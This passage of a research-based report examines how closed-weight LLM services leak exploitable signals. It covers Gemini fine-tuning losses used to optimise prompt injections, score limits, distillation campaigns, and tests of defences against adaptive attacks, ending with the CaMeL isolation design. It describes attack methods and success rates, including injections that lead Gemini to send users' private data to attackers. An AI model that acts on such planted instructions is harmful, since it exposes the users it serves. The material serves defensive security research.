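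The severity of the dilemma depends on where a provider sets the limits. A developer who wants a better model has no use for a job that leaves it unchanged, so banning only those jobs would barely affect honest customers. Restrictions would affect them more if they also excluded gentle training that someone has a good reason to choose, or if averaging losses hid a single faulty example that a developer is trying to find. Labunets and colleagues give reasons to expect these effects but do not measure them. Google kept reporting losses but made them less precise, a milder step than withdrawing them.

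Other defenses looked weaker. A provider can scan training files for malicious content, but earlier research had shown that attackers can disguise it, and a prompt injection doesn't have to look malicious at all. Keeping the loss formula secret didn't stop this attack either, because the researchers didn't need to know how Google calculated $K(X)$.

Other providers offered similar controls, and Labunets and colleagues thought the same approach might work on some of these providers' services, but they published success rates only for Gemini. OpenAI tightened one of the relevant settings around January 2025, before the researchers had sent it any report, and they do not know why.

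### What Google offers now

The restricted service lasted about another month. In May 2025, Google deprecated Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, which left the Gemini API with no model that customers could fine-tune. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025) gives the deprecation as the reason fine-tuning ended and does not mention the attack. It directs customers to Vertex AI and says that Google plans to bring fine-tuning back to the API.

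Google Cloud still offers fine-tuning, now for much newer models. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite on 19 October 2026. Google added 3.8 Flash on 20 November. The two models that Labunets and colleagues attacked through the fine-tuning service are retired, so the attack success rates of 65.3% and 82.0% are historical results, not estimates for the models Google sells today.

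The conflict remains with later models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists the training loss at each step among the figures customers receive for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with charts that update while the job runs. Customers can also get the loss on a separate validation set. The guide does not specify whether the limits Google introduced for the Gemini API in April 2025 also apply to this service. Finding out how much its losses reveal about the current models would require a new test.

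## How much security do closed weights give, and how should providers design defences?

Keeping its weights private gives a provider four benefits. Outsiders can't run calculations directly on the model, and they can't strip out its safeguards on their own computers. The provider can log what they do and ban them, and it can fix every copy of the model at once. Interface leaks mostly weaken the barrier to direct calculation and leave the other three benefits largely intact. Those three are better reasons to keep a dangerous model closed.

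### What leaks weaken and what they leave alone

Someone with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would lower the loss. Gemini's fine-tuning service reported only the loss itself, with some noise, so Labunets and colleagues had to score large batches of candidate inputs to find good ones. This was slow and recovered only part of the information the weights would have given them. Google's security researchers have since planned for such attackers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* treats grey-box access as realistic and cites the fine-tuning study as evidence that outsiders can often approximate a model's loss indirectly.

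None of the leaks in Hooda's three studies lets anyone remove safeguards offline. A fine-tuning service can still let users remove them online, because training on the wrong examples can undo a model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced models, cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed model through its fine-tuning API. It also cites one in which researchers undid the safety training of an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. According to the proposal, removal is far cheaper and irreversible when the weights are public. The provider of a hosted model can refuse the training job or delete the result.

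Customers can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its replies, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the working record that a model produces before its final answer. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. These campaigns fit the argument about leaks well, although the useful information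 was in the replies and not in scores.

Even when an interface leaks information, the provider can still log and ban users. A search through an interface leaves a record on the provider's servers, unlike a search on downloaded weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and surveillance. It is a selection of notable cases, so it can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches. Records also help only if someone acts on them, and Labunets and colleagues met no rate limit on their fine-tuning jobs.

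Providers of closed models can also still patch every copy. Google's restrictions on fine-tuning applied to all its API customers, though they came about four and a half months after the researchers reported the problem. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

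### The case for closed weights

Most of the protections that providers have built since 2024 work only on hosted models. Anyone who has the weights can choose not to run a guard model, and Casper and colleagues call such external filters trivial to disable. They add that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's built-in safeguards, so resistance to tampering can only make removing them more laborious. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models tuned to ignore safeguards. CTC West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark on terrorist misuse, in which open-weight models modified to stop refusing requests had almost no guardrails left.

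The case for closed weights is strong, but it applies to some attackers more than others. A person who wants help making a weapon benefits greatly from a copy of the model without safeguards. Someone planning a prompt injection has no use for such a copy, because the target is another person's assistant, which runs on the provider's servers with its safeguards in place. That attacker needs a way to measure progress, which closed weights withhold but leaks through the interface can partly provide. A provider can therefore reasonably count closed weights as a major safeguard against misuse and a much weaker one against prompt injection.

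Closed weights also keep a model's abilities from determined misusers only until an open-weight model catches up. Open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large international group of experts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. The delay is valuable if defenders use it, for instance to fix software flaws that the closed model can find.

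Open weights have benefits that a security comparison leaves out. They let independent researchers study a model closely and spread control over the technology more widely. The Singapore document therefore treats openness as a model-by-model decision, since releasing some models openly might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate power. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act. Models have become far more capable since then, so that conclusion is a weak guide to the most advanced models of 2026.

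### Returning fewer or coarser scores

For years, providers have limited the token scores they return. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a well-known service that returned only sampled text or the log-probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Its researchers still recovered the hidden probabilities, using a separate feature that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) showed that restricted scores could still reveal part of a commercial model's weights. Limits were still common in 2026, when *Beyond Indistinguishability* reported that providers typically returned scores for at most 20 tokens.

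How much such a limit protects depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the 20 listed probabilities add up to 0.98. All the other tokens share the remaining 0.02, so someone who wants to copy the model's typical behaviour loses very little. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) proves more generally that when a service returns properly normalised probabilities, the remaining uncertainty is the total probability of the hidden tokens. But an attacker who wants a reply that begins with a one-in-a-million token learns almost nothing from the list, because the token would stay off it even if its probability doubled. Gemini's fine-tuning loss gave attackers the information about such tokens that the list leaves out.

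Rounding a loss hides little. Doubling a reply's probability lowers its loss by 0.69, which still changes the reported figure about 69% of the time if the provider rounds to the nearest whole number. Averaging hides more, because the same improvement moves an average over 32 different examples by only about 0.02. Developers mostly watch the average during training, so averaging usually hinders them less than coarse rounding would, although it makes a single bad example harder to find.

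Withholding the model's reasoning seems to have reduced distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The methods included restricting access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). But a fall in harvested data doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in what the copy learns. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, trained copied models further by trial and error, as a real competitor probably would. Data easily obtained from current APIs then improved the models' reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. They concluded that a defence probably fails if it leaks enough for someone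 to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

Hooda's papers don't recommend limiting scores as a general solution. Labunets and colleagues doubt that restricting training options will work, and Feng and colleagues mention noisy answers only as a possibility. Providers introduced the limits on token probabilities. These limits are worth keeping where few customers need the probabilities, but a provider shouldn't expect them to stop an attack that uses only the model's replies.

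### Reviewing every service that answers

Limiting the information one service returns achieves little if users can get it from another, as they could when Gemini's fine-tuning losses revealed what the limits on its token probabilities withheld. A security review of either service alone could easily have missed the problem.

*Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, a report by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues on a November 2025 research seminar, includes a working group's proposal for assessing risk across whole systems. The group recommends both finding the easiest path for an attacker and adding up the risk over all feasible paths, since several moderate weaknesses can matter even when none stands out. For a model provider, the paths include training, scoring and moderation services as well as the chat interface.

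Such a review can usefully check whether a customer can choose an input and get back a signal that depends on the protected model or its guard. UK AISI's automated search succeeded when its only feedback was whether a guard had blocked each attempt. If a provider also sold access to that guard as a moderation service that returned a numerical harm score, a search could probably succeed with fewer queries. The provider could use a different classifier for the public service, but it would then have to maintain both.

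The general advice to assess the whole system comes from the seminar and from Hooda's dissertation, which emphasises how components interact. Labunets and colleagues argue for assessing fine-tuning services in particular. They compared several providers' controls and offered the comparison as a starting point for assessing the risk.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Hooda's papers are most direct about the need for testing. Feng and colleagues published their attack partly to encourage stronger evaluations before companies came to rely on stateful defences. Google's researchers also concluded that defences need stronger evaluation, based on their own tests of how often a hidden instruction made Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker.

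Hooda and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, an attack adapted to the defence did at least as well as one built against the undefended model. In some of the other combinations, they suspect the defence disrupted the attack's search without making the model safer, so a good evaluation should include both adapted and unadapted attacks. One defence looked for unusual text. Even with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless material, the best attack got past it more than 90% of the time.

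Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with the responses the model should have given. Attacks built against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When Google then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, the results were much less reassuring.

| Task the attacker exploits | Attack | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
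|---|---|---|---|
| Sending email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Sending email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Sending email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Creating a calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Creating a calendar event | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Creating a calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Training nearly stopped Beam Search, which adds strings of random tokens, but helped much less against the two attacks that use ordinary language. TAP had the highest success rate on both tasks against both models, and it is the only one of the three attacks that doesn't use the target model's probabilities. Hiding those probabilities would therefore not have stopped the most successful attack in these tests. These figures are for the models alone, without the other safeguards Google adds to its products.

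When Google added a warning after the untrusted material, telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private details with someone they trust. Google found that the adversarial training did no noticeable harm to the model's general abilities.

Even a 6.2% success rate is high if an attacker can try repeatedly. With ten independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed about 47% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly states that in late 2025 prompt injection was succeeding less often, but sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still bypass safeguards about half the time. Google's researchers conclude that training alone can't make a model immune and recommend separate defences at every layer of the system.

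### Watching accounts as well as queries

Providers can detect some attacks only by looking at many queries together. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The prompt looks harmless alone, but variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns.

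Watching each account separately isn't enough either. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 each, which is not much for a business customer. At that rate, an attacker could spread UK AISI's search of about 660,000 queries over roughly a thousand accounts, although the blocked attempts would attract more attention than harmless-looking prompts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests and replaced banned accounts.

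Anthropic has responded with tools that look for coordination between accounts and with stricter checks on the education, research and start-up programmes that fraudsters exploited. Some of the burden of these checks falls on honest applicants. Feng and colleagues point out that a stateful defence that bans users after far fewer suspicious queries would also ban many more innocent users.

UK AISI and the providers make most of the case for monitoring across accounts. Javaheri and colleagues also expect defences that analyse queries in batches to work better against distillation. Hooda's 2023 paper serves instead as a warning, because its attacks defeated a defence that kept a separate record for each account.

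### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The defences so far try to stop an attacker from fooling the model. Another approach is to assume that the attacker will sometimes succeed and to limit the damage. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) takes this approach for assistants that use tools such as email and calendars. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that extends it, CaMeL separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted material. It also tracks where each piece of information came from.

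If a user asked an assistant to find the latest invoice in their inbox and send it to their accountant, CaMeL would handle the request in four steps.

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a plan as a short program: find the invoice, look up the accountant's address and send the message.
2. A quarantined model reads the emails and extracts the information that the plan needs. It has no access to tools.
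3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can't send anything and the plan doesn't change. Separation alone wouldn't be enough if the user had asked the assistant to reply to the address in the invoice, because an attacker could change the address without changing the plan. The labels mark the address as coming from an untrusted email, so the interpreter can refuse to send private data there.

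CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks, while completing tasks about as well as before, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). Google got much worse results from training alone, although on different tests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which restricts the tools a program can use. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a legitimate message from one carrying stolen data, whereas CaMeL checks where the data in each message came from.

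One drawback of the design is that someone has to write policies strict enough to prevent harm but loose enough to permit ordinary work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also notes that the plans use a form of Python, whose features make it hard to prove in advance that no information can escape. The design also suits some requests badly. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever their manager's latest email says, the email has to determine the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

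CaMeL isn't Hooda's work, but it resembles the second half of his dissertation, where he argues that surrounding components can make up for a model's weaknesses. It also addresses the problem in his Gemini paper unusually well, because it doesn't depend on secrecy. An attacker with a perfect measure of the loss, or even with the weights, could fool the quarantined model more reliably but would still face the same policy checks.

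CaMeL would not stop every attack in that paper, however. Many of the 40 test injections were designed to make Gemini give a false answer, such as the wrong output for a piece of code. The quarantined model could still return that answer, and the user might believe it. CaMeL also does not protect against jailbreaks, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whose instructions the system treats as trusted. Providers still need guard models and account monitoring to defend against jailbreaks.
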